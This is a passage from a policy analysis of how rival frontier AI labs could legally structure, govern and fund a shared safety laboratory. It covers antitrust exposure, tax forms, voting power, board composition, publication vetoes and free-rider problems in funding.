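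MCC was founded in 1982, before the Act. Congress gave existing ventures 90 days from 11 October 1984 to file, so MCC had until 9 January 1985. It filed on 21 December 1984, and the Justice Department published its notice on 17 January 1985.

A venture must also report every change in membership within 90 days to keep the limit on damages. MCC filed on 27 July 1996 and again on 30 August. According to the August notice in the Federal Register, Harris and two smaller companies had joined as associates and three other members had left.

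MCC's filing of 11 February 1999 was more detailed, listing changes project by project, including Eastman Kodak's entry into two projects and the end of a third project. Boeing, once a shareholder, had left. Rafael, an Israeli firm, and Spain's Telefónica had joined, which the Act allows because its nationality rules apply only to joint production. The government took 104 days to publish the notice in the Federal Register. The delay didn't harm MCC because its new members' protection would have begun after 30 days anyway.

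A shared AI laboratory would be subject to the same publicity. If Meta left, for example, anyone could read about it in the Federal Register, although the notice wouldn't have to explain why.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that NCRPA notices will rarely help AI labs, because urgent security work moves too fast for formal contracts. This objection is fair when two engineers want to compare notes on a new attack the same day, but it is much weaker for a shared body, which begins with a written agreement and can notify its research programme once.

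### Four AI cases

Joint interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, is the easiest case. It is likely protected because it is "experimentation" and "systematic study" under the Act. The labs could lose protection for part of the project if they added a clause that falls outside the Act by restricting members' other research, such as a promise by each lab to stop its own interpretability work and rely on the shared team.

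Shared tests for dangerous capabilities are nearly as safe, at least while the labs only build the tests, run them and compare results. Running a test on Lab A's commercial model is a systematic study, and exchanging the scores is an exchange of research information, even though the Act mentions product testing only for products that the venture makes itself, which Lab A's model is not. Protection becomes doubtful if the results come with information that the researchers don't need, such as a planned release date or expected price. The laboratory could avoid most of this risk by giving each lab its own detailed scores and publishing only what outsiders need.

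A common standard for release is harder to protect. The Act protects a standards development organisation only if its procedures provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Three leading labs writing rules in private would probably not meet the openness and balance requirements. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI might qualify if it gave smaller developers, users and outside scientists a real part in the process.

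Even then, the limit on damages would cover the organisation but not the labs that helped write the standard. The Act also covers only voluntary standards. If the labs went further and agreed never to release a model that failed, they would be restricting what each of them sells. Protection is therefore doubtful for the standard and probably absent for the promise to obey it, although a court could still find the promise reasonable.

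An agreement to slow training has no protection under the Act, which excludes restrictions on members' own research and production. A court might treat the agreement as a limit on output, which can be illegal per se. If the court applied the rule of reason instead, the labs would want to argue that a slower race is safer, but *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a precedent against that argument. Engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful.

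A 1969 case against the car industry is also an uncomfortable precedent. The Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association, alleging that their joint programme to develop pollution controls had become an agreement to hold those controls back. The companies settled that year without admitting it. The government objected that the car makers had slowed a safety technology, whereas AI labs would be slowing the product itself to make it safer. A judge might find that difference important, but the labs couldn't rely on it in advance.

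### The lawsuit over a slowdown

The last of these questions is already in court. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in *Buist v. Anthropic*. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so made the subscriptions worth less.

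The case grew out of Amodei's essay of 12 September, in which he called for a coordinated slowdown and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the labs didn't need to wait for one. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" and contains no internal documents.

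The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down by itself, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They also don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their case depends on showing that several chief executives made an agreement by publicly welcoming the same idea, which is far from obvious. They will also have to show that a slowdown happened and harmed subscribers. But even a weak case can frighten a company's lawyers when damages are tripled and the class includes millions of people. An NCRPA notice filed now couldn't reduce the damages, because the suit was filed first.

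### Guidelines, agencies and a bill

For twenty-four years, the federal *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* described what the Justice Department and the FTC would normally leave alone, though they were not law. This included joint research where at least three independent rivals outside the collaboration had the means and incentive to do similar work. A shared laboratory with three frontier labs as members would probably have qualified, but one that included every leading lab might not have.

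The FTC and DOJ withdrew their competitor collaboration guidelines in December 2024. They said that court decisions had moved on and that the methods of analysis were out of date, according to Mondaq's *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance*. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace the guidelines, as DLA Piper reported in *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). Their questions cover information and data sharing, among other subjects, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The agencies were still working on the replacement in July, and no new guidelines seem to have appeared by early December.

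The gap seems to have affected the Frontier Model Forum, an association created to share security information. Meserole told Congress that its members had discussed how to identify distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of someone else's, but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Distillation is one of the members' main security problems. Just Security cites this testimony in support of a change in the law. The labs' lawyers may be too cautious, though, and the labs have other reasons to keep secrets.

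Officials have shown little sympathy for a broad exemption. Giving his personal opinion in September, FTC chair Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, since the two together could protect them from new competitors (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the labs' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

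A narrower proposal, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is before Congress. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 23 July, and two House members introduced a companion bill. The risks listed in the bill include help with biological or cyber weapons, theft by a hostile state, and a model escaping the control of the people responsible for it.

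Under the bill, companies could exchange information and assistance about these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of a model if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

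This would change the answer for the fourth case. Labs could agree to slow training if they named a specific risk, not just a general wish for more time. They could still be sued, and would then have to prove in court that the exemption applied. The bill's information-sharing provision expressly rules out price-fixing and boycotts, but the bill doesn't repeat this for agreed delays. The requirement of an exclusive safety purpose should rule out both practices anyway, though clearer wording would help. Senators also tried to add a narrow AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

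Antitrust experts mostly prefer guidance to an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most members of a panel thought that existing law could deal with genuine safety cooperation if the agencies explained how they would apply it. One noted a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, similarly thinks that labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

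A large weakness of guidance is that it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. Just Security points out that the agencies told companies in 2014 that they could share information about cyberattacks, yet Congress still had to pass an exemption in 2015. The article comes from people who developed an earlier version of the proposal and whose institute advised the bill's sponsors, so they have an interest here. But *Buist* supports their point, because no letter from the Justice Department would have prevented four subscribers from suing. A review letter also takes months, which is too slow for an emergency but not for a laboratory that the labs expect to run for ten years.

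### Merger review and shared directors

Antitrust law can treat the creation of a joint company as a merger. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and the Supreme Court applied it in 1964 to two chemical firms that had formed a company together. A joint laboratory that sells nothing is unlikely to violate Section 7, but one that took over all its owners' safety teams might, because the owners would no longer compete on safety research.

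The legal form affects who has to notify the government in advance. If six labs each put $250 million into a new corporation, each would buy shares worth more than the filing threshold, about $134 million in 2026. They would probably all have to file and then wait 30 days. In an LLC, an owner normally files only if it gains the right to at least half the profits or half the assets on dissolution, so six equal owners would not have to file. The rules exempt the formation of a 501(c)(3) or 501(c)(6) body. The government can still challenge any of these arrangements later.

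Section 8 of the same Act bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, unless the companies are small or compete very little. An OpenAI executive couldn't sit on Anthropic's board but could sit on the shared laboratory's board next to an Anthropic executive, because a laboratory that sells nothing doesn't compete with either company. That could change if the laboratory began selling safety tests and OpenAI sold them too.

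The rule also limits the choice of independent directors, since a person who sits on the boards of two rival AI companies may already be violating it before joining a third. Choosing an LLC probably wouldn't avoid the rule. The Act refers to corporations, but in 2023 the FTC applied it to businesses that weren't corporations.

### The European rules

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. A regulation that took effect in July 2023 exempts whole categories of joint research from this ban. Lawyers call it a block exemption because companies that meet its conditions don't need individual approval.

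To qualify for the exemption, all the parties must have full access to the final results for further research and commercial use. If they are competitors, their combined share of the relevant markets must not exceed 25%. The exemption doesn't apply if the parties limit their output or stop each other from doing independent research in unrelated fields. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably exceed 25% together if regulators looked at a market for frontier models. A laboratory they owned jointly could still be lawful, but they would have to assess for themselves whether its benefits outweighed the harm to competition and whether consumers got a fair share of those benefits.

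In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for using technical meetings with Daimler to agree not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. A group of labs would make the same mistake if it agreed on a safety standard and promised not to exceed it.

### Charity, business league or taxable company

A shared body that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) pays no federal income tax on gifts or on income from its charitable work, but any private benefit from its activities must be incidental. A school for political campaign staff lost a well-known case on this point in 1989. The Tax Court did not object to the teaching, but found that the school benefited one party too much because nearly all its graduates went to work for Republicans.

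The tax regulations are stricter still for research. A body can't qualify as a scientific charity if it does research only for the companies that created it, or if it keeps the patents and doesn't make them available to the public. Ordinary product testing doesn't count as scientific research. A laboratory that publishes its methods for anyone to use has a good chance of qualifying. One that checks each member's model before release looks much more like a contractor, though it might apply under the separate heading of "testing for public safety". Companies can't deduct gifts to a public safety testing body as charitable contributions.

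If only a few labs fund the laboratory, the tax authorities would probably treat it as a private foundation. To avoid that status, a charity normally needs about a third of its support from the public, and each large donor counts towards that third only up to 2% of total support. If six labs supplied the whole budget, their money would count for only 12%. A private foundation may not buy or rent things from its main donors, even at a fair price, so Google could lend the laboratory computing power free of charge but couldn't sell it any. Wider funding from philanthropists or government would help the laboratory reach the one-third threshold.

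A 501(c)(6) association, the form the Frontier Model Forum chose, has an easier test. The association may serve business interests, but only those of a whole line of business. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld the denial of this status to an association of muffler dealers who all held Midas franchises. An association also can't exist mainly to perform services for individual members. Research on how to monitor AI agents should pass, but running a private test for each member before each launch might not. Like a charity, an association pays the ordinary 21% corporate tax on profits from unrelated business.

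A taxable corporation pays that 21% on all its profits, but a laboratory that spends everything on research won't have any. Its losses are the bigger problem. Suppose six labs each pay $20 million for shares in a corporation that spends the $120 million on research and earns nothing. The labs can't deduct the price of their shares, and the corporation has no profit to offset with its loss. An LLC is usually taxed as a partnership, so each lab can deduct its $20 million share of the costs. The corporation could get a similar result by charging the labs research fees, much as MCC charged for its programmes.

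### Deductions and the research credit

Members can generally deduct dues to a 501(c)(6) association as a business expense, apart from any part that pays for lobbying. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) are harder to deduct. From 2026, a corporation can deduct only the part of its total charitable giving above 1% of its taxable income, and it can't deduct more than 10% of that income. A company with taxable income of $100 billion that gave away $500 million would deduct nothing, because its first $1 billion of gifts doesn't count. If the company gets research of similar value in return, however, the payment isn't a gift, and the company can normally deduct it as a business expense.

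Each deducted dollar saves a profitable company 21 cents in federal tax. A lab that makes a loss saves nothing until it has profits to set the deduction against.

The research credit reduces a company's tax bill directly. Under its simplified method, an extra dollar of qualifying research in the United States earns a credit of up to 14 cents. A lab can count everything it spends on its own researchers' wages and on renting computers for them, but only 65% of what it pays an outside contractor. Congress raised this share to 75% for payments to a qualifying research consortium, which must be a 501(c)(3) or 501(c)(6) body that exists mainly to do scientific research for at least two unrelated companies. A private foundation doesn't qualify. The Frontier Model Forum probably doesn't either, because it does little research of its own.

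On $10 million of research spending, the credit is at most $1.4 million for work inside the lab, $1.05 million through a consortium and $910,000 through an ordinary contractor. Using a consortium instead of a contractor therefore adds up to $140,000, or 1.4% of the money spent, but the credit is still up to $350,000 less than for work inside the lab. An LLC may avoid this disadvantage. If every owner is free to use the results in its own business, each can probably treat its share of the LLC's wages and computing costs as its own.

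The rules for each form are as follows. Those for a chartered body depend heavily on the statute that creates it.

| Form | Antitrust position | Merger filing | Tax on the body | What a lab can deduct | Share of payment that counts for the research credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jointly owned corporation | NCRPA protection for research; damages limit needs a notice | Likely for each stake above about $134 million | 21% of profits | Research fees, but not the price of shares | 65% of research fees |
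| LLC | Same | Usually none if no owner has a half share | None; the owners pay | Its share of the costs | Probably all of its share of wages and computing |
| 501(c)(6) association | Same | Exempt | Only on unrelated business | Dues, except the part for lobbying | 75% of research payments, if the body mainly does research |
| 501(c)(3) organisation | Same | Exempt | Only on unrelated business, plus a small tax on investments if it is a private foundation | Gifts, between 1% and 10% of taxable income; research fees in full | 75% of research payments, if the body mainly does research and isn't a private foundation; nothing for gifts |
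| Chartered body | Any immunity in the statute; otherwise the same | Depends on its corporate form | Usually none on fees | Compulsory fees, usually | Depends on its tax status |

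## How should ownership shares and board seats be divided?

A lab's share of a jointly owned company is a poor guide to its power there. An owner with 25% can have as much power as one with 40%, or none at all, depending on the majority the owners' agreement requires. The founders of a safety research body should probably have equal votes on a short list of major decisions and leave the rest to a board with a majority of independent directors. No owner should be able to stop the research body from publishing a finding about that owner's model.

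### Three ways to set the shares

Equal shares are the easiest to agree on, and MCC, Bellcore and the oil industry's MWCC all used them. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, explains that co-owners often settle on equality or another crude rule because a more precise one would start arguments. Some leading law firms used to divide profits among partners strictly by age, which gave nobody a financial reason to work harder but apparently avoided disputes.

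Equal shares are harder to defend when one owner pays much more than another. SEMATECH kept equal votes despite very unequal dues, and its cap on the largest payments helped. Shares proportional to payments are normal among investors and reward a lab for contributing more. But the owners have to recalculate them whenever payments change, and the richest lab can buy control.

The labs could also divide shares by size or expected benefit. Farm marketing cooperatives commonly give each farmer votes in proportion to the value of the crops they deliver, and a laboratory could similarly count how many tests each owner orders. Revenue is easier to check, but it favours companies with large businesses outside AI. Suppose Labs A, B and C pay $40 million, $35 million and $25 million a year, and have revenues of $300 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion:

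| Rule | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Money paid | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Revenue | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |

Under the revenue rule, Lab A could pass almost anything alone. Dividing shares by expected benefit would be fairer in principle, but nobody can observe how much a lab gains from a safety method. Each lab would exaggerate its benefit if that brought it more votes and understate it if that lowered its bill.

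### How to measure voting power

The Banzhaf index measures how often an owner's vote can change the result. The geneticist Lionel Penrose worked out the underlying idea in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965, according to Felsenthal and Machover's *Voting Power Measurement* (2004).

To calculate the index, list every combination of owners that can pass a motion. An owner is critical to a combination if the motion would fail without its vote. If *c*(*i*) is the number of combinations to which owner *i* is critical, its index is

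*β*(*i*) = *c*(*i*) / [*c*(A) + *c*(B) + *c*(C)]

With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, no lab can win alone, so only four combinations matter. The table lists the critical labs in each one under three voting rules:

| Labs voting yes | Combined share | More than 50% needed | More than 60% needed | Two-thirds needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 75% | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| A and C | 65% | A, C | A, C | Motion fails |
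| B and C | 60% | B, C | Motion fails | Motion fails |
| A, B and C | 100% | None | A | A, B |
| **Index for A, B, C** | | **1/3, 1/3, 1/3** | **3/5, 1/5, 1/5** | **1/2, 1/2, 0** |

If a motion needs more than 50%, any two labs can pass it. Each lab accounts for two of the six cases in which a winning coalition would lose without a particular member, so C has as much power as A.

If a motion needs more than 60%, B and C together fall just short, so A has a veto. A is critical in three winning coalitions, and B and C in one each.

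If a motion needs two-thirds of the vote, A and B must both agree and C's vote never matters, even though C pays a quarter of the costs. C's lawyers might have asked for the higher threshold, thinking it would protect a small owner.

The index measures only how power is divided under one rule, so comparing scores between rules can mislead. Felsenthal and Machover recommend also looking at the chance that an owner's vote decides the result, assuming every owner is equally likely to vote yes or no. With three owners, this chance is *c*(*i*)/4. Lab A's chance is 1/2 under both a simple majority and the two-thirds rule. Its index rises from 1/3 to 1/2 under the two-thirds rule only because C's index falls to zero.

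In 1971, James Coleman distinguished between the power to block a motion and the power to get one passed. Under the two-thirds rule, A can block every motion that would otherwise pass. But A can rescue only one-third of failing motions by changing its vote, compared with half under a simple majority. A high threshold therefore protects large owners from decisions they dislike but makes it harder for them to get their own motions passed.

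An owner with votes can be powerless even under simple majority rule. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives an example of four voters with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the three largest voters form a majority, so those three have equal power and the fourth can never change the result.

Gelman and colleagues object to the index because it assumes that voters decide at random and independently of each other. They tested that assumption against American and European elections and rejected it. Labs wouldn't vote at random either. If B and C always wanted to publish research and A never did, A would lose every vote on the subject under a simple majority, despite its 40%.

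Luther Martin, a delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787, made a similar mistake. He feared that the large states would combine against the small ones in Congress, but politicians turned out to divide more by party, region and economic interest than by the size of their states. Labs may likewise divide more over openness or risk than by size.

The exact fractions are therefore not very reliable, but whether an owner has a veto or no power at all depends on the rules, not on how anyone votes. The founders should check every combination before they sign, and again whenever an owner joins or leaves.

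### Control over what the contract leaves out

Voting power matters most when the labs' agreement doesn't settle a question. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines ownership as the right to decide any use of an asset that the contract doesn't cover. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then finds that it could sell more. If the contract doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print more.

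These leftover rights affect what people are willing to invest. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) describes a power plant built beside a coal mine. Years later the plant needs cleaner coal, which the contract doesn't specify, and the mine's owner can demand a high price because coal from elsewhere costs too much to transport. A plant owner who foresees this may build in a worse place to avoid depending on one mine. Buying the mine would solve the problem, but the mine's manager would then have less reason to look for improvements, because her new boss could take part of the gain.

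A lab that rebuilt its internal testing around a shared laboratory controlled by a rival would be in the plant's position. The rival could later refuse to support the lab's new type of model, or ask for something in return. To avoid this risk, the lab might keep its own testing system and use the shared one only for show.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extends the theory to many owners. If five labs own the shared laboratory and one builds a tool that is useful only with access to it, the labs will bargain over the gains after the tool is built. In the model, each lab receives what it would add, on average, if the owners joined a group one at a time in random order. The lab that built the tool is credited with its value only in orders where the group controls the laboratory as soon as that lab joins.

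If no other lab's help is essential, the model gives the part of the tool's value that its builder can expect to keep with *n* owners:

| Who controls the laboratory | Part the builder keeps | With five owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The builder alone | All | 100% |
| One other lab alone | 1/2 | 50% |
| A majority of the owners, if *n* is odd | 1/2 + 1/(2*n*) | 60% |
| All the owners, each with a veto | 1/*n* | 20% |

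Under majority rule, a lab would spend $10 million to build a tool if the tool was worth more than about $17 million. If each of the five owners had a veto, the tool would have to be worth more than $50 million, because the other four could each demand a share of its value. Hart and Moore therefore conclude that at most one party should have a veto over an asset. They allow exceptions for physical assets that the owners build together, which might include a jointly financed computing cluster.

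In their model, majority voting is best when several owners matter about equally to the project. If one owner's investment matters far more than everyone else's, that owner should have control. Taken literally, this means a frontier lab that supplies nearly all the computing power should run the shared research body.

The history of VISA suggests a limit to that advice. Bank of America created VISA and licensed it to other banks. According to Hansmann, VISA's growth slowed because banks feared that Bank of America would exploit them once they depended on it, so Bank of America sold VISA to the banks that used it. Rival labs would have the same fear about a testing system that one of them owned.

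### When everyone benefits from the research

Hart and Moore's advice fits assets that an owner can keep others from using, but every lab can use a published safety method, whether or not it helped pay for it. Besley and Ghatak find in *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* that a project of this kind should belong to whoever values its results most, even if someone else makes the investment.

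In their example, a government can spend 2 to improve a school. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that works with the children. If the government owns the school, the charity knows the government will finish any improvement it starts, so the charity pays nothing. The government would spend 2 to gain 1, so it doesn't start. If the charity owns the school, it needs the government's help to finish, and they split the total benefit of 6 equally. The government would spend 2 to gain 3, so it goes ahead.

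This supports giving more votes to the labs that care most about safety, not simply to those that pay most, though it is still hard to identify those labs. The result also depends on smooth bargaining. A later discussion paper, *Government versus private ownership of public goods*, finds that when bargaining is difficult, as it often would be between rival labs, the best owner depends on technology as well as on how much each side values the project.

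The two theories also give different reasons to accept or reject independent directors. Hart and Moore would generally give outsiders no control, because outsiders could demand part of the gains and so weaken the owners' incentive to invest. This concern is weaker for a director who earns a fixed fee and has no share of the gains. Under the other theory, control should go to whoever values the results most. The public then has a strong claim, since it would suffer most from a dangerous model, and independent directors are a rough way to represent it.

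### Owners who want different things

Hansmann thinks that disagreement among owners is one of the largest costs of shared ownership. Owners spend time arguing and forming alliances, and majority voting can produce a bad decision even when everyone is honest. Suppose five labs with equal shares vote on whether to release a testing tool. The two with open-weight models would each gain $10 million, and the three with closed models would each lose $1 million. The labs reject the release by three votes to two, although it would bring them a net gain of $17 million.

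When two or three owners of a firm want different things, they often manage their differences by negotiating. Larger groups usually avoid such differences by choosing owners who want the same thing. For example, a farmers' cooperative typically sells a single crop, even though selling several would save money and reduce risk.

Frontier labs can limit the shared laboratory to work they agree on, even though they can't remove their differences. Some have other businesses worth many times their AI products, some release their models' weights and others don't, and their leaders disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. But every lab has reason to want a good test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, whatever it thinks about open weights. If the laboratory ran a general programme on "safe release", the labs would argue over their differences at every budget meeting.

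*When Should Control Be Shared?* argues that Hansmann and the other theorists overlook a common compromise, in which managers make most decisions but other parties can veto the kinds that put their interests most at risk. For instance, a lender may be able to veto the sale of important assets but has no say in what the company charges its customers.

A veto of this sort protects its holder better than a board seat, because the rest of the board can't outvote it. It also causes less deadlock than a supermajority rule for everything. In simplified form, a veto is worth having if

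(1 − *q*) × *y* × *L* > *q* × *x* × *G*

Here *q* is the proportion of proposals that are good, *G* is the gain from a good one and *L* is the loss from a bad one. The chance that the veto holder blocks a good proposal is *x*, and the chance that a bad proposal goes ahead without a veto is *y*. A sale of the laboratory could do permanent damage, so *L* is large and a veto makes sense. A veto makes less sense for routine research, where most proposals are reasonable and mistakes do little harm.

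The paper also finds that enforceable duties of good faith make it safer to leave decisions to managers. Labs that weakened directors' legal duties in an LLC agreement would therefore need more vetoes.

### Who should sit on the board

If each founding lab gets one board seat, every lab stays informed and can protect its investment. This is quick to set up and works well enough for a few companies with similar aims. But each director has an employer to please, and no director represents anyone outside the founding labs.

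Thomas would have the member companies of his proposed regulator elect a smaller number of industry directors instead of each holding a seat. An elected director needs support from several labs, so one company would find it harder to push through rules that mainly suited itself. Having fewer industry directors also keeps the board small. If independents outnumber industry directors by two, a board with a seat for each of six labs has 14 members, while a board with three elected industry directors has eight.

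The method of election affects whether a minority of labs can win a seat. If five labs elect three industry seats and each lab casts one vote per seat, three labs that agree can fill all three. Under cumulative voting, each lab gets three votes and can give them all to one candidate, so the other two labs can be sure of winning one seat together. With only three founders, elections would save little and could leave one founder without a seat. Thomas accepts that founding labs may need a seat each at first, and would switch to elections once membership passed a set number.

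He would give independent directors two or three more seats than industry directors, as FINRA does with its 12 public and 10 industry governors. A mostly independent committee would nominate each new independent director, who would then need separate majority votes from the industry directors and the sitting independents. Companies would find it harder to dismiss a director as hostile or ignorant after approving them, and they couldn't appoint a friend without the independents' consent.

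Thomas wants independents with good judgment and experience of challenging powerful organisations, more like activist investors than eminent academics. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. He suggests that a committee from industry, government, civil society and politics select the first group, since there are no sitting independents to approve them. That would suit a private laboratory too, because if the labs chose the first independents themselves, those people would then help to approve their own successors.

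Under dual approval, the industry directors can keep a seat empty for a year by rejecting one demanding candidate after another. Thomas's government supervisor could veto a bad candidate, but that wouldn't fill the seat, and a private laboratory would have no such supervisor. The laboratory's agreement could let an outgoing independent director stay until a successor arrives, or let an outside scientific body fill the seat after 90 days.

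A director who is independent when appointed may not stay independent. Nguyen and colleagues raise this worry about FINRA and call it "composition drift". A director might advise an AI start-up, buy shares in a chip maker, or start hoping for a job at one of the labs. A rule that forbids only material business with an owner could allow all of these.

The 12–10 split is fragile. If all ten industry governors vote together, they need only two public governors to reach the 12 votes needed for a majority. On a board of any size where independents lead by two or three, an industry bloc would likewise need only two of them. A larger lead would help, as would annual disclosure of directors' interests, a limit of one or two terms, and a ban on working for any owner for several years after leaving the board.

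Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. These directors would have their own loyalties, but they would be less likely to share the labs' interests. Reserved seats would make more sense on a body that certifies models for the world than on a small research company.

### Which decisions need the owners' consent

Vetoes and supermajority rules should apply to decisions that could take an owner's property or change what it agreed to join. Each lab should have one vote on these decisions, so that a two-thirds rule requires four of six labs, regardless of their shareholdings.

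| Decision | Consent needed |
| --- | --- |
| Making an owner pay more than it promised, or disclosing its trade secrets | That owner |
| Changing the laboratory's purpose, selling it, or distributing profits | All owners, and a majority of independent directors |
| Admitting or expelling an owner, taking on large debts, or raising total spending above an agreed limit | Two-thirds of owners, without the vote of an owner facing expulsion |
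| The yearly budget within that limit, and the choice of director of research | A majority of the board |
| Research topics, test methods, hiring and publication | No owner |

Publication is the hardest test of this list. Suppose the shared laboratory finds that Lab A's new model will help a user attack a water system, and Lab A doesn't want anyone outside to know.

If the three owners in the earlier example voted by shares, the result would depend on the threshold. B and C could publish over A's objection if the decision needed more than 50% of the vote, but not if it needed more than 60%. Under the two-thirds rule, A or B could block a finding about its own model but C could not, so the laboratory might publish only its smallest owner's failures.

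Excluding A from the vote doesn't solve the problem. B would then hold 35 of the remaining 60 percentage points, about 58%, so under a simple majority rule it could decide alone whether to embarrass its main competitor. B might also vote to keep quiet, expecting A to do the same when the laboratory found something wrong with B's model.

Hansmann gives evidence that co-owners are bad at punishing each other. Hardware shops often own the company that supplies their brand and central services, but fast-food restaurants rarely do. He argues this is because a fast-food brand has to discipline or drop outlets that damage its reputation, which is hard when those outlets own the company. A public finding about an owner's model can harm that owner as much as a punishment would.

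Lab A probably shouldn't have a veto, though there is a reasonable case for one. Its interests conflict sharply with the laboratory's, which is the situation that *When Should Control Be Shared?* uses to explain targeted vetoes. A may also provide less access to its models if it can't control the results. But it would use the veto mainly against accurate findings. Suppose 90% of the findings that the laboratory wants to publish would have a benefit of 10 each, and the rest would do harm of 10 each. If A blocks nine in ten of the good ones, the veto loses 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1 per finding. If specialist review already stops half of the harmful ones, the veto prevents at most 0.1 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.5 per finding. These numbers are invented, but they would have to change a great deal to justify the veto.

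In the economic models, the other side could pay A to drop its objection, but the people who drink the water aren't owners and can't make A an offer.

Control can instead pass to other people when a conflict arises. Hart describes venture capital contracts under which investors take control of the board if a start-up's earnings fall below a set level. Similarly, the research body's agreement could transfer every decision about a finding on a model from one of its owners, lab A, to the independent directors. Directors from all the labs, including A's rivals, would stand aside, and A would keep only its right to a short review before publication.

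A would also benefit from giving up the veto. If owners could suppress bad results, outsiders would not trust a favourable report on A's model, because they would assume that A had blocked unfavourable ones.

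## Who should pay, and how can the promise to pay be enforced?

Every lab that benefits from shared safety research has a reason to let the others pay for it. The founders therefore have to set what each lab owes and make sure that a lab loses more by not paying than it saves. The largest labs can probably provide cash easily. At current sales, 1% of revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic alone would be more than $1 billion a year. Good staff and access to unreleased models are much harder to secure.

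### Why each lab would rather not pay

Suppose three labs are thinking of funding a shared laboratory, and every dollar it spends on research is worth 50 cents to each of them. A dollar of research then produces $1.50 of benefit in total, but the lab that paid for it gets back only 50 cents. The table gives Lab A's net gain in a year:

| | Neither other lab pays | One other lab pays $100 million | Both pay $100 million |
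| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A pays $100 million | −$50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| Lab A pays nothing | $0 | $50 million | $100 million |

If all three pay, each gains $50 million. But Lab A is $50 million better off if it keeps its money, whatever the others do. The same is true for the other two labs, so none of them pays and all three gain nothing.

If a dollar of research is worth *v* dollars to each of *n* labs, the research is worth doing when *n* × *v* is more than 1, but no lab will pay for it alone when *v* is less than 1. A lab that withholds a payment of *P* gains (1 − *v*) × *P*. Real labs don't know *v*, and it differs between them. A lab for which *v* is above 1 will do the research by itself and let its rivals read the results, which may be one reason labs publish some of their own safety work.

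The problem is milder if the labs expect to work together for years. Suppose the other two labs would stop paying as soon as Lab A did. Lab A would gain $100 million in the first year and nothing afterwards, so by the third year it would be worse off than if it had kept paying. With three labs, the threat to stop paying is believable because the remaining two only break even. With six labs, it is much less believable. If one drops out, the other five still gain $150 million each, so they will probably keep paying and let the sixth benefit for free.

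### Penalties, exclusion and matching money

A penalty of more than $50 million would make Lab A pay for one year. But if it has promised to pay for four more years, leaving now saves it $50 million a year, or $200 million in total, so a single exit fee of $60 million won't keep it in. The fee has to start above $200 million and fall as fewer years remain.

Matching money from a government or a foundation makes each lab's own dollar buy more research. If an outsider adds a dollar for every dollar that Lab A pays, Lab A's dollar buys $2 of research, which is worth $1 to Lab A. So a one-for-one match only removes Lab A's loss. To give Lab A a positive reason to pay, the match for each dollar must be more than 1/*v* − 1, where *v* is the value to each lab of a dollar of research. That threshold is $1 here, and it would be $1.50 if a dollar of research were worth only 40 cents to each lab. With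 a match of $1.10, the outsider would owe $330 million a year once all three labs paid. SEMATECH's federal match was roughly one for one.

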